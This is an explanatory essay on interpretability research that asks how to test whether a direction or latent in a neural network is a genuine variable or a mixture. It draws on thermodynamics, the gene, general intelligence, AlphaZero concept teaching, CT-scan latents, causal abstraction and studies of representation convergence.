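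The researchers treated "Y has at least as high a number as X" as if it meant "X can reach Y", then checked whether this relation satisfied the axioms.

| Axiom | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A state can reach itself | Compare runs with the same conditions but different particle positions | One number accounts for 99.5% of the variation in the other |
| If X can reach Y and Y can reach Z, X can reach Z | None needed | True of any ranking by a single number |
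| Two changes can happen side by side | Join two half-boxes into one picture | Correct order in 99.95% of cases |
| A change possible for a whole system is possible for a part | Mask part of each picture | Same order in 94.2% of cases |
| Splitting and rejoining makes no difference | Insert a wall, then remove it | Numbers before and after agree about as well as in the first test |
| A speck of dust makes no difference | Insert smaller and smaller pieces of another gas | Agreement approaches 100% |

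These tests mainly check how the network orders states. If the network cubed all its numbers, every pair of states would stay in the same order, but the numbers would no longer add up as entropies do. The researchers therefore also combined parts of two gases and compared the network's number for the combined gas with the weighted sum of its numbers for the original two. The sum accounted for 97.7 per cent of the variation in the number for the combined gas.

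They then compared the network's number with the textbook entropy of such a gas, which, apart from constants, is

N × ln[u(v − b)],

where N is the number of particles, u is the energy per particle, v is the area per particle and b is the area that each particle makes unavailable to others. For each value of N, the points lay close to a straight line. But each value of N needed its own line, so the network had not learned a common scale for gases with different numbers of particles. Its training gave it no reason to, because both clips in a pair always came from the same run.

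Someone who had never heard of entropy could have run most of these checks. But she would first have had to ask which state of an insulated gas came later, and that question already suggests a quantity that never decreases.

### Predicting orbits without a force law

A network can also predict well without learning the variable that a physicist would expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, including in solar systems it had not seen. The simulations used Newton's law, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to

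m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

The researchers then trained the model a little further to output the force on a planet. A few examples should have been enough if it had already been using Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. They also used a program to search for a short formula that fit the predicted forces. The program returned different formulas for different samples of solar systems, none of them like Newton's.

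Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force, and someone who knows a planet's ellipse and timing can predict its position without knowing the force. The experiment doesn't prove that the model contained no trace of the force, since further training might have failed to use that trace. But it shows that accurate predictions are weak evidence that a model has learned the law behind its data. The same team found that models trained on Othello tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves.

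### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside the network for concepts that human players might lack.

They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, so that the concepts involved were likely to be ones it had learned late. In each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction v, using as few activations as possible, that satisfied

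v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the preferred and rejected lines, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

A layer has thousands of activations, so it is easy to find a direction that fits one position but has no meaning in others. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected positions that fitted each direction and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to copy the full version's moves on some of them. They tested this student on the remaining positions and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

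Next they tested the concepts for novelty. They recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the AlphaZero activations than from the human ones. This removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

Finally, four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions and tried to solve new ones. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one position, most players would use a rook to capture a pawn or piece on the edge of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side.

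The players learned from examples, without a name or definition for any concept. This suggests that people can pick up at least some of what AlphaZero has learned before anyone can put it into words. But comparing four players before and after training cannot show whether they learned a particular concept or got used to AlphaZero's style. The evidence from the student networks is stronger on this point because it includes a comparison with random positions.

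The concepts may also be less foreign than the novelty test suggests. A pattern that passes the test is less typical of human games, but some human may still have thought of it. Schut and colleagues observe that many of the concepts combine familiar chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. The grandmasters may have mostly learned when to apply ideas they already had.

### One feature explained and one still unexplained

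In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) searched for unfamiliar signs of disease in abdominal CT scans. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Merlin, a model that processes such scans, and tested which latents predicted illness one to four years later. They did the same for radiology reports and laboratory results, using data from 41,628 patients in all.

A language model labelled each image latent by comparing the reports of patients whose images activated it strongly with the reports of patients whose images did not. A label counted as successful if it separated new cases of the two kinds at least 75 per cent of the time. Labels succeeded for 88.6 per cent of the latents from reports but only 52.5 per cent of those from images.

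One of the failures, called I76, predicted sepsis and bacterial pneumonia. Radiologists looked at the scans that activated it most and saw severely swollen loops of bowel filled with fluid. Doctors already knew that a blocked bowel can lead to infection. The automatic method had failed to name this familiar sign because radiologists don't consistently mention it in the reports the method relied on.

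Another image latent, I87, is still unexplained. It predicted 96 of the 141 illnesses tested, and between 73 and 93 of these associations reappeared in each of three separate groups of patients. After Holland and colleagues adjusted for age, smoking, weight and other signs of disease, 52 of the 96 associations (54 per cent) remained, compared with 27 per cent for all latents together. A latent for fluid in the abdomen kept only 14 of its 68 associations, which suggests that it had mostly been a sign of general illness.

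The team also covered small cubes of the scans and measured how much I87 fell. In 15 patients, it fell most when they covered the liver, the spleen, the veins near them and the first part of the small intestine. I87 was more common in people whose gallbladder had been removed, but this did not explain I87's predictions.

I87 could be an unrecognised sign of disease. It could also be a mixture of several known signs, and a mixture would be expected to predict many illnesses. The repeated results do not show which it is, because the researchers applied the same trained autoencoder to every group of patients. The results show that whatever I87 measures is related to later illness in different hospitals, but not that a newly trained autoencoder would find I87 again or that Merlin uses it as a single variable.

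### Locating a variable without saying what it means

Pierucci and colleagues call the study of variables for which people have no adequate concept *xeno-interpretability*. They count a variable as identified once researchers can find it reliably, measure it and change it with predictable effects. They count it as interpreted only once researchers can also say what it represents.

One proposal is to look for a structure that recurs in many contexts and affects the model's behaviour when researchers change it, but that has no good, stable description in words. Its effects may not make sense to a person either. For instance, raising a variable might make it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". Researchers could measure this effect precisely without knowing why the model has such a variable.

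They argue that a model's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. Any description is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle put all descriptions of properties in a numbered list. Suppose a model has infinitely many possible internal states, and call some of them state 1, state 2 and so on. Now define a property that state 1 has exactly when it lacks the first property on the list, that state 2 has exactly when it lacks the second, and so on. This property differs from every one on the list in at least one state, so no finite description picks it out.

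Real networks have a finite number of states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Every property can therefore be described by listing the states that have it, but most properties need a very long description. A network with only 20 states has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible properties. Only 1,023 binary strings have fewer than ten digits, so at most about one property in a thousand can have a description that short.

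The mathematics is correct, but nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that play no part in any calculation, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger objection follows from their counting computer code as a form of description. A network's weights and rules fit in a computer file, so any distinction the network calculates has a finite description, namely the part of the file that calculates it. No such network can therefore calculate a property that has no finite description.

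The argument would also apply to a gas, whose molecules can be grouped in a vast number of ways. Yet temperature, volume and a few other variables are enough to predict most of what an engineer needs to know. The important question for a neural network is whether the distinctions it uses can be described briefly enough for people to understand.

No example has been confirmed yet. Pierucci and colleagues catalogue possible types, such as the "echoid" and the "latent attractor", but state that all of them are hypothetical. The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts, so those were not beyond human understanding. I87 is probably the closest candidate, but nobody has shown that it is a single variable or that changing it has consistent effects on Merlin.

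This is only weak evidence that such variables are rare, because researchers cannot use probes to look for them and often judge features from sparse autoencoders by how easily people can describe them. An example would also be hard to confirm, since nobody can prove that a suitable concept will never turn up. I76, for example, had no label until someone looked at the scans.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that more advanced systems will find unfamiliar concepts mainly in mathematics and fundamental physics, where people have often replaced their own concepts with better ones. It argues that such a system would probably not find a radically better way to recognise dogs than by the features people use. I76 and the AlphaZero concepts loosely fit this prediction, but they are too few to test it.

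### New words and translations into text

If a model uses a variable that has no name, researchers could give it one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, proposed teaching models new words for this purpose. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The researchers add an entry for an invented word and train only its numbers until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. People can then use the word in ordinary sentences.

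In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and other colleagues taught models new words for things such as flattery, wrong answers and text of a certain length. They then asked the models what each word meant. To check a definition, they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the models behaved the same way.

Some definitions that passed this check worked as instructions to the model but would not have explained the concept to a person. The researchers also found "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that look unrelated to the concept but have a similar effect on the model. These experiments started with concepts that people already had. To make a word for an unknown variable, researchers would first have to identify the variable by some other method, because they would need examples in which it is high.

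Other methods translate activations directly into text. Pierucci and colleagues describe a *natural language autoencoder*, in which one step turns activations into a written description and another tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. It resembles a sparse autoencoder with sentences in place of latents. The accuracy of the rebuilt activations shows how much information the text preserved.

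Even if accuracy is high, the text might not mean what it appears to mean, because the two steps could come to share a code in which odd word choices carry information that a human reader would miss. Something similar happened in experiments cited by Pierucci and colleagues, where programs that started with human language drifted away from ordinary usage as they learned to cooperate on a shared task, but still communicated successfully. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because the part of the activations that the text misses might contain a variable without a name, several familiar variables that the description left out, or noise.

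The *Jacobian lens* finds patterns of activations that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. It can reveal a familiar idea that has not yet appeared in the output, but it is poorly suited to finding a variable that we have no word for.

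## Tests that separate a genuine variable from a mixture

Researchers can test whether the scan feature I87 is one variable or several without knowing what it represents. Black separated temperature from heat without settling what heat was, and similar tests work on neural networks. Any of these tests can pass a mixture or reject a genuine variable.

### Agreement of independent measurements

One test is to measure a quantity in several independent ways and see whether the results agree within their errors. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the American philosopher William Wimsatt calls whatever passes this test *robust*. His procedure is to collect independent methods, look for what stays the same across them, find out how far the agreement extends, and explain any failures. Explaining a failure can be as useful as finding agreement. For example, when two methods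 gave different entropies for steam, Pauling traced the gap to disorder in ice.

Suppose three methods each have a 10 per cent chance of giving a misleading result. If they fail independently, all three fail together only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each method's failures come from a fault that all three share, they fail together at least 5 per cent of the time. Wimsatt warns that people who wrongly assume independence see an illusory robustness.

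Joule's values for the mechanical equivalent of heat passed this test well because he got them from electric currents, compressed air and stirred water, which have little in common. Galileo was in a weaker position when he invited astronomers to look at Jupiter's moons. Corfield (2008) points out in *Mathematical Robustness* that the robustness of the moons was exactly what was in dispute, and everyone who saw them was relying on the same new instrument. The moons were real, but the "mesosomes" that biologists saw in early electron microscope images of bacteria were artifacts, bag-shaped membranes that came and went depending on how people prepared the samples.

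Measurements of a genuine variable can disagree if the instruments are poor, as temperature readings did with Regnault's mercury thermometers. Agreement cannot show that a quantity is a single thing, because careful measurements of hage (height times age) would agree too.

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan drew a stronger requirement from the history of the thermometer. People noticed that fire makes things hotter, snow makes them colder and ice melts when it warms. These facts suggested a common cause, so it made sense to look for one quantity with simple, reliable relations to as many of them as possible. On Filan's account, a property is more real the more things it affects and the more simply it affects them. The simplicity condition favors absolute temperature over absolute temperature raised to the power 2.7, which is related to all the same things but in a more complicated way.

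Filan treats agreement between instruments as evidence, but not proof, of a common cause. The instruments would also agree if they measured two different properties that rise and fall together wherever people can observe them. The evidence is therefore stronger when the instruments work differently and agree over a wide range.

### Equal values, equal effects

A genuine variable should be *sufficient* for its effects, meaning that equal values have equal effects however those values arose. Entropy passes this test when a gas is heated and expanded by two different routes, because the gas ends with the same entropy and behaves the same way afterwards. Temperature fails as a measure of heat, because melting ice absorbs heat without getting hotter.

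In Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, the philosopher James Woodward states the idea precisely under the name *conditional irrelevance*. Take a candidate variable X, the finer details Y beneath it, and an effect E. The details are irrelevant to E given X if three things hold:

- Changing X can change E.
- Changing Y can change E.
- Once an experimenter has fixed X, no further change in Y that is compatible with that value of X changes E.

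The positions and speeds of molecules come very close to meeting this definition for the large-scale behaviour of a gas, once we fix its temperature and other thermodynamic variables. The last condition is demanding because every permitted rearrangement of the molecules has to leave the effect unchanged.

A small example shows how a mixture fails. Let u and v be two variables in a system, let the candidate be z = u + v, and let the outcome be 2u + v.

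| u | v | z = u + v | Outcome = 2u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The value of z is 4 in both rows, but the outcomes differ, so z is a mixture. We can see what z leaves out by rewriting the outcome:

2u + v = 1.5z + 0.5(u − v).

A prediction from z alone leaves out half the difference between u and v. If a dataset contains only cases where u and v are equal, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), that difference is always zero and the outcome is exactly 1.5z. z then predicts perfectly, and more data of the same kind would never show that it is incomplete. Height predicts schoolchildren's vocabulary for a similar reason, since both increase with age.

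A mixture can also pass if we test it on only one effect. The quantity w = 2u + v is sufficient for the outcome above by definition. But if the system has a second outcome, u + 3v, w is not sufficient for it. The (u, v) pairs (3, 1) and (2, 3) both give w = 7, but their second outcomes are 6 and 11. Wind chill has the same limitation, since its formula works for bare skin but not for water pipes. Woodward stresses that details are irrelevant only relative to a chosen effect, so a candidate variable needs to pass the test for many effects.

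A variable's failure to predict one effect doesn't prove that it is a mixture either. Momentum alone can't predict how far an object will travel before a given force stops it, but it can predict how long the object will take to stop, and knowing the mass and speed separately wouldn't improve that prediction.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that requires only observations. It holds when no other feature of the input gives further information about the outcome once we know the chosen variables. This is easier to check than Woodward's condition, but the test wouldn't work either if u and v moved together.

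### Running the sufficiency test on a network

Researchers could run the sufficiency test on a network by swapping activations between inputs that have the same value of z.

1. Choose a candidate direction z, an effect it is supposed to determine, and a larger group of activations that might contain its parts.
2. Find two inputs with equal values of z that otherwise differ as much as possible.
3. Run the network on one input, replace the chosen group of activations with those from the other input, and let the remaining layers run.
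4. Check whether the effect has changed.

If the first input has u = 3 and v = 1 and the second has u = 1 and v = 3, the swap changes the outcome from 7 to 5. Swapping only the part of the activations along z would change nothing, because z is the same for both inputs. The researchers should also swap activations between inputs with different values of z, to check that a swap at this point can affect the outcome.

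The hardest choice is how much to swap. Swapping too large a group brings along unrelated information from the second input, which may make a genuine variable appear to fail. If the group is too small, it may leave out u or v, and a mixture may pass.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. Suppose a direction responds to formal writing, but formal sentences in the dataset also have longer words. Two inputs with the same z will then usually match in both formality and word length, so swapping them won't show whether z mixes the two. To separate them, the researchers would have to write formal sentences with short words and casual ones with long words.

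Some existing experiments come close to this test. Nanda and colleagues kept only ten directions in the modular addition network's neurons, and it still gave the right answers. Those ten directions are therefore sufficient together, but this doesn't show that each is a single variable. The autoencoder latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" fails the test because it is inactive both on "short" and on words that start with other letters, so its value does not determine the first letter.

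### Specific effects under intervention

In an intervention test, researchers change a variable by the same amount in several ways. The intended effect should change equally each time, and anything the variable is not supposed to affect should stay the same.

Total cholesterol is a standard example of a quantity that fails these tests. It is the sum of LDL and HDL, and in the simplified example LDL raises the risk of heart disease while HDL lowers it. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* describes hypothetical studies that changed people's cholesterol through diet. Some find that higher cholesterol increases heart disease and others find the opposite, depending on which kind each diet changed. Treating LDL and HDL as separate variables removes the contradiction. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* notes that the effect of total cholesterol would remain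 ambiguous even in a study with no hidden causes and no random error.

The usual way of steering a network can hide this problem. Suppose that u and v lie along perpendicular directions in the activations. Adding to the direction for z raises both equally, so each extra unit of z is half a unit of u and half a unit of v, and the outcome rises by 1.5. Because this happens on every input and at every steering strength, the researchers might conclude that they had found a single variable. They would discover the mixture only by raising z through u alone, which adds 2 to the outcome, or through v alone, which adds 1.

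Large interventions can also have effects simply because they disrupt the network. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend matched controls, which are other changes that disrupt the network equally. For steering, this could mean pushing the activations the same distance in random directions. Conversely, removing a genuine variable may have little effect if the network can reach the same answer another way.

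Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl to set out what each kind of evidence supports. For a model that refuses harmful requests, they separate three questions:

- Do certain activations predict refusal?
- Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
- On a particular prompt where the model complied with a harmful request, would a certain change have made it refuse?

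A probe can answer only the first of these questions. Steering experiments can answer the question about average refusals, for the prompts and changes tested. Answering the question about a particular prompt also requires assumptions about what would have stayed the same.

Even a good intervention leaves several explanations that fit the results equally well. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetized. The filings look, weigh and feel the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method cannot recover them as separate variables. In their view, successful steering shows that a direction can be used to control behaviour, but the direction may still combine several concepts.

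They also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged each claim's strength by its verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates", so some of those claims may have been meant less strongly.

How well researchers need to separate variables depends on the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, sorting inputs into two classes works even if the recovered variables are scrambled combinations of the real ones. Steering requires recovering the right group of related variables, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires recovering each variable separately. A mixture could therefore work well in a filter for harmful requests but cause side effects in an edit.

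### When to split a variable

In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) notes that researchers can reach different conclusions about the causes in a system depending on which variables they use. He defends criteria for choosing variables, and his later paper illustrates two of these criteria with a pigeon trained to peck at red targets.

A scarlet target makes the pigeon peck, but so does a target in crimson or any other shade of red. "Red" is a better variable than "scarlet" because it covers all the conditions under which the target's colour makes a difference.

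This preference for coverage could go too far. Suppose that tickling also makes the pigeon peck. We could define a variable that is "on" whenever the pigeon sees red or is tickled, and it would cover more cases than "red" alone. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that Woodward's theory does not effectively restrict which variables are allowed.

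Woodward answers that two variables are distinct if every combination of their values is possible, and that we lose information by merging them. An experimenter can tickle a pigeon whether or not the target is red. A blindfold blocks the effect of the target but not the effect of tickling, which nobody could predict from the merged variable. Researchers can therefore try to split a suspicious direction in a network by looking for a change that, like the blindfold, blocks one of its influences and leaves another alone.

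This criterion depends on what experimenters can do. Nobody could block one part of a gene's function separately from another until Benzer had enough viruses. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* argues more generally that scientists should justify their variables by the measurements and modelling techniques they have, and calls this constraint the "tyranny of availability".

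### Simple laws and new data

A useful variable should appear in a simple law that also holds for data not used to find the law. The specific heat of mercury met this standard because a single value was enough to predict the final temperature when mercury and water were mixed in any proportion.

New data help only if they include cases where u and v differ. The law "outcome = 1.5z" holds for every new case with u = v, but it predicts 6 for both (u, v) = (3, 1) and (1, 3), where the actual outcomes are 7 and 5.

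A genuine variable can fail this test if researchers describe it badly. The Othello network's board followed no simple rule when researchers labelled the pieces "black" and "white", but it followed a very simple one when they used "mine" and "yours".

### Causal abstraction and its limit

*Causal abstraction* combines laws with interventions. Researchers propose a simple algorithm for a task, match its variables to parts of a network, and check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

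One task in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is to take two pairs of items and decide whether the pairs are either both equal or both unequal. A natural algorithm has one variable, L, for whether the items in the left pair are equal, and another, R, for the right pair. It answers "yes" if L and R match.

In the input A, A, B, C, the first two items match and the last two don't, so L is true, R is false, and the answer is "no". In D, E, F, F, L is false and R is true. If we run the algorithm on A, A, B, C but give L its value from D, E, F, F, both variables are false and the answer becomes "yes". Researchers then make the same swap in the network. They run it on A, A, B, C, replace the part of its activations that they matched to L with the values from D, E, F, F, and check whether its answer also becomes "yes". They repeat this for many pairs of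 inputs and count how often the network and the algorithm agree.

Before a swap, researchers use an *alignment map* to re-express the activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for L and others for R. In most work the map is linear, so each coordinate is a direction. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, however complicated.

Sutter and colleagues proved that researchers can match any algorithm to any network if there is no limit on the map, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every possible answer, and that the network solves the task.

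Activations uniquely identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can determine the input from them, compute what L and R should be, and convert the swapped values back into activations that produce the required answer. The map then contains the variables whether or not the network uses them.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by also matching algorithms to networks that could not do the task. On the comparison task, a complicated map reached over 80 per cent agreement with a network whose weights were still random. They also tested language models on completing sentences. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a complicated map, untrained models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly.

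Linear maps were more informative. In a model with 410 million parameters, agreement under a linear map rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complicated map gave nearly perfect agreement throughout training. But a network may represent some variables in ways that no linear map can recover. Researchers must therefore choose between a restricted map, which can miss a genuine variable, and a flexible map, which can create a false one. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Barbiero and colleagues make the related point that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation.

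Testing on new data provides a partial safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, agreement was low. The map had learned facts about particular names rather than a general variable for their order.

### Random baselines and the number of candidates

Another safeguard is to compare results with those from random networks or shuffled labels. Sutter and colleagues' complicated maps fail this comparison, as do many of the usual scores for sparse autoencoders.

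A genuine variable can fail a test that compares the trained network with a random one. A probe for a simple property of words may work equally well before and after training, even if only the trained network uses the property. A mixture can also pass the test, because training gives networks many structures that random ones lack, and some of them are mixtures.

A pass is also weaker evidence when there are many candidates and few are genuine. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents, of which 100 are genuine variables, and a test passes 90 per cent of the genuine ones and 5 per cent of the rest. It passes 90 genuine latents and 495 others, so only 15 per cent of the passes are genuine. A second test with the same error rates would leave 81 genuine latents and about 25 others, or 77 per cent genuine, provided the two tests make independent errors. If both use the same narrow dataset, a mixture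 that passes one will probably pass the other.

### Natural latents

We can also ask whether another observer would use the same variable. In *Natural Latents* (2025), the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden, or *latent*, variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's variables contain hers.

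Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know the variable, the observations give no further information about one another.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out the variable from any one of the observations alone.

This is the redundancy condition in a later version of *Natural Latents*. The earlier version required only that we could drop any one observation without losing information about the variable.

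The temperature of a gas in equilibrium very nearly meets both conditions. We can estimate it accurately from any reasonably large part of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one part by measuring those in a distant part.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's meets the mediation condition, she can calculate hers from his. Both parts of the gas contain information about the temperature. Bob's variable must capture all the information the parts share, so it must include the temperature, though it may include other information too.

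Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker condition gives this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of one part of the gas as his latent variable, because once that state is known, the other part adds no information about it. Alice's variable must then be calculable from that part alone. Bob could equally have chosen the other part, so Alice's variable must be calculable from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

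The result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The same side will almost always be more common in both batches, unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who has seen one batch is left, on average, with about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about which side is more common in the other, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The theorem implies that the coin's bias almost determines which side is more common.

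The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into separate observations. Many systems also have no natural latent. The redundancy requirement is too strict for many everyday concepts, since nobody can tell from one atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. *The Plan* (2025) describes checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems.

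A mixture can also be a natural latent, as Thomson's model of intelligence shows. In the earlier example, two tests used 6,400 and 3,600 of the 10,000 abilities and had 2,304 in common. The relation we would expect between their scores from the total of all the abilities alone is

6,400 × 3,600 ÷ 10,000 = 2,304.

This is the whole relation between the two scores, so if the abilities follow a normal distribution, the scores give no further information about each other once we know the total. This is the mediation condition. One test gives only a rough idea of the total, but a battery with ten tests of each of the four kinds in the earlier example would account for about 97 per cent of the total's variation, so two such batteries very nearly meet the redundancy condition.

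Two psychologists could thus translate reliably between their measures of general intelligence even if Thomson was right and the total was a mixture. Natural latents depend on what we can infer about some observations from others, so we still need interventions to tell a genuine variable from a mixture.

### The tests and the cases

The table compares the main cases. "None found" means nobody appears to have published the test. For networks, the sufficiency test is to swap activations between matched inputs, or something equivalent. Researchers have seldom tried this, although it uses the same tools as ordinary interventions.

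| Case | Independent measurements | Sufficiency | Interventions | Laws on new data | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Air thermometers agree | Passes for the direction of heat flow, fails for the amount of heat | Passes | Passes for mixtures | None found |
| Energy | Joule's methods and Mayer's calculation agree | Passes for the heat that work produces | Passes for friction in water, mercury and iron | Better data on air confirm Mayer's method | None found |
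| Entropy | Heat measurements and counting agree | Passes for which state can come first | Only indirectly, for example by heating | Passes for chemical affinity | None found |
| Gene | Ratios, maps and visible chromosomes agree | Passes in peas, fails in Benzer's viruses | Show that it has separable parts | Passes for gene maps | None found |
| General intelligence | Test batteries agree, as they would for a mixture | Fails, since some tests have more in common than *g* | A study of schooling counts weakly against it | Predicts examination results | Fails against Thomson's dice |
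| Circles in modular addition | Several teams found them | Passes for ten directions together | Passes | Passes on sums outside the training data | Passes for number helices in language models |
| "Mine" and "yours" in Othello | Two kinds of probe agree | None found | Passes | Passes on new games | Passes with the labels "black" and "white" |
| Belief states | Probes only | None found | None in the original study | Passes, with the shape predicted in advance | Passes against shuffled states |
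| Character count | Averages, probes and dictionary features agree | None found | Passes | Passes for the "@@" prediction | None found |
| Autoencoder latents | Many differ between training runs | Fails for "starts with S" | Mixed results | Descriptions often predict activity | Usual scores are nearly as good for random versions |
| I87 | None found | None found | Only by covering parts of scans | Mostly passes in three groups of patients | None found |

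## How far the comparison with physics holds

Most of these tests came from work on heat, gases and engines. A neural network is a different kind of object, so a test that works on a gas might reveal much less about a network.

### Laws for every gas, variables for one network

Clausius's argument shows that every substance has an entropy, but a variable found in one neural network may not exist in any other. *Interpretability through two lenses* quotes the physicist Bill Bialek, who described physics as partly "a search for principles that are simple and universal" and biology as partly a celebration of diversity. If networks are more like organisms than gases, researchers may have to start again with each one.

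But a variable can be real without being universal. Fruit flies don't have the gene that makes peas round or wrinkled, but the idea of a gene, and the ways of testing for one, apply to both species. Similarly, each hidden Markov model has its own belief states, but we calculate them all with the same rule.

Networks also obey some general laws. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe quantities that stay constant during training. The simplest case is a network with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by both. If training proceeds in very small steps, the weights change at the rates

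da/dt = −gb and db/dt = −ga,

where g is the rate at which the error rises with the product ab. Both a² and b² then change at the rate −2gab, so a² − b² stays the same. Weights of 4 and 1 could become 8 and 7, for example, because 16 − 1 and 64 − 49 are both 15. The law holds for any training data, although ordinary training takes larger steps and obeys it only approximately.

However, this law describes weights and does not explain what any activation represents. Simon and colleagues also warn that most large-scale statistics of networks follow no simple general law, or seem to follow none until someone plots them against the right quantity.

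### Do separately trained networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on the same representation of the world, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that produced the most similar activations in a vision model. They did the same for the captions in a language model and counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

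*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a model's size can inflate some measures of agreement. When a layer has many activations and the sample has few inputs, measures that compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs give a positive score even for unrelated representations. Depth can also inflate the score, because researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 possible pairs, while two with 40 and 80 have 3,200, so the best match between the deeper models will tend to be higher by chance.

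Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of layers. They counted only agreement above what the shuffled data usually produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a common global measure and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85.

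They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on how far apart they are. Points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 10, though the distances differ. They regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

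Even the agreement on neighbours is fairly coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured an overlap of 0.135 between one vision model and one language model, so on average between one and two of the ten neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million captioned pictures instead of 1,024, the overlap fell to 0.008. Both models may pick the same car when a collection contains few cars. In a larger collection, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the models share broad categories but not finer structure.

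Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think the question of global convergence is still open. In one family of language models, Gröger and colleagues' correction turned a rising trend with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's features alone, so it need not mean that larger models agree less. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend did not change direction. They also attribute at least part of the fall in neighbour overlap to the stricter test, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are much closer together.

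Captions are another source of error, because one caption describes only part of a picture. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) compares this to Spearman's 1904 observation that noise in two measurements weakens the correlation between them. Better captions may not close the gap, however, since Koepke and colleagues found no fine-grained agreement even with richer ones.

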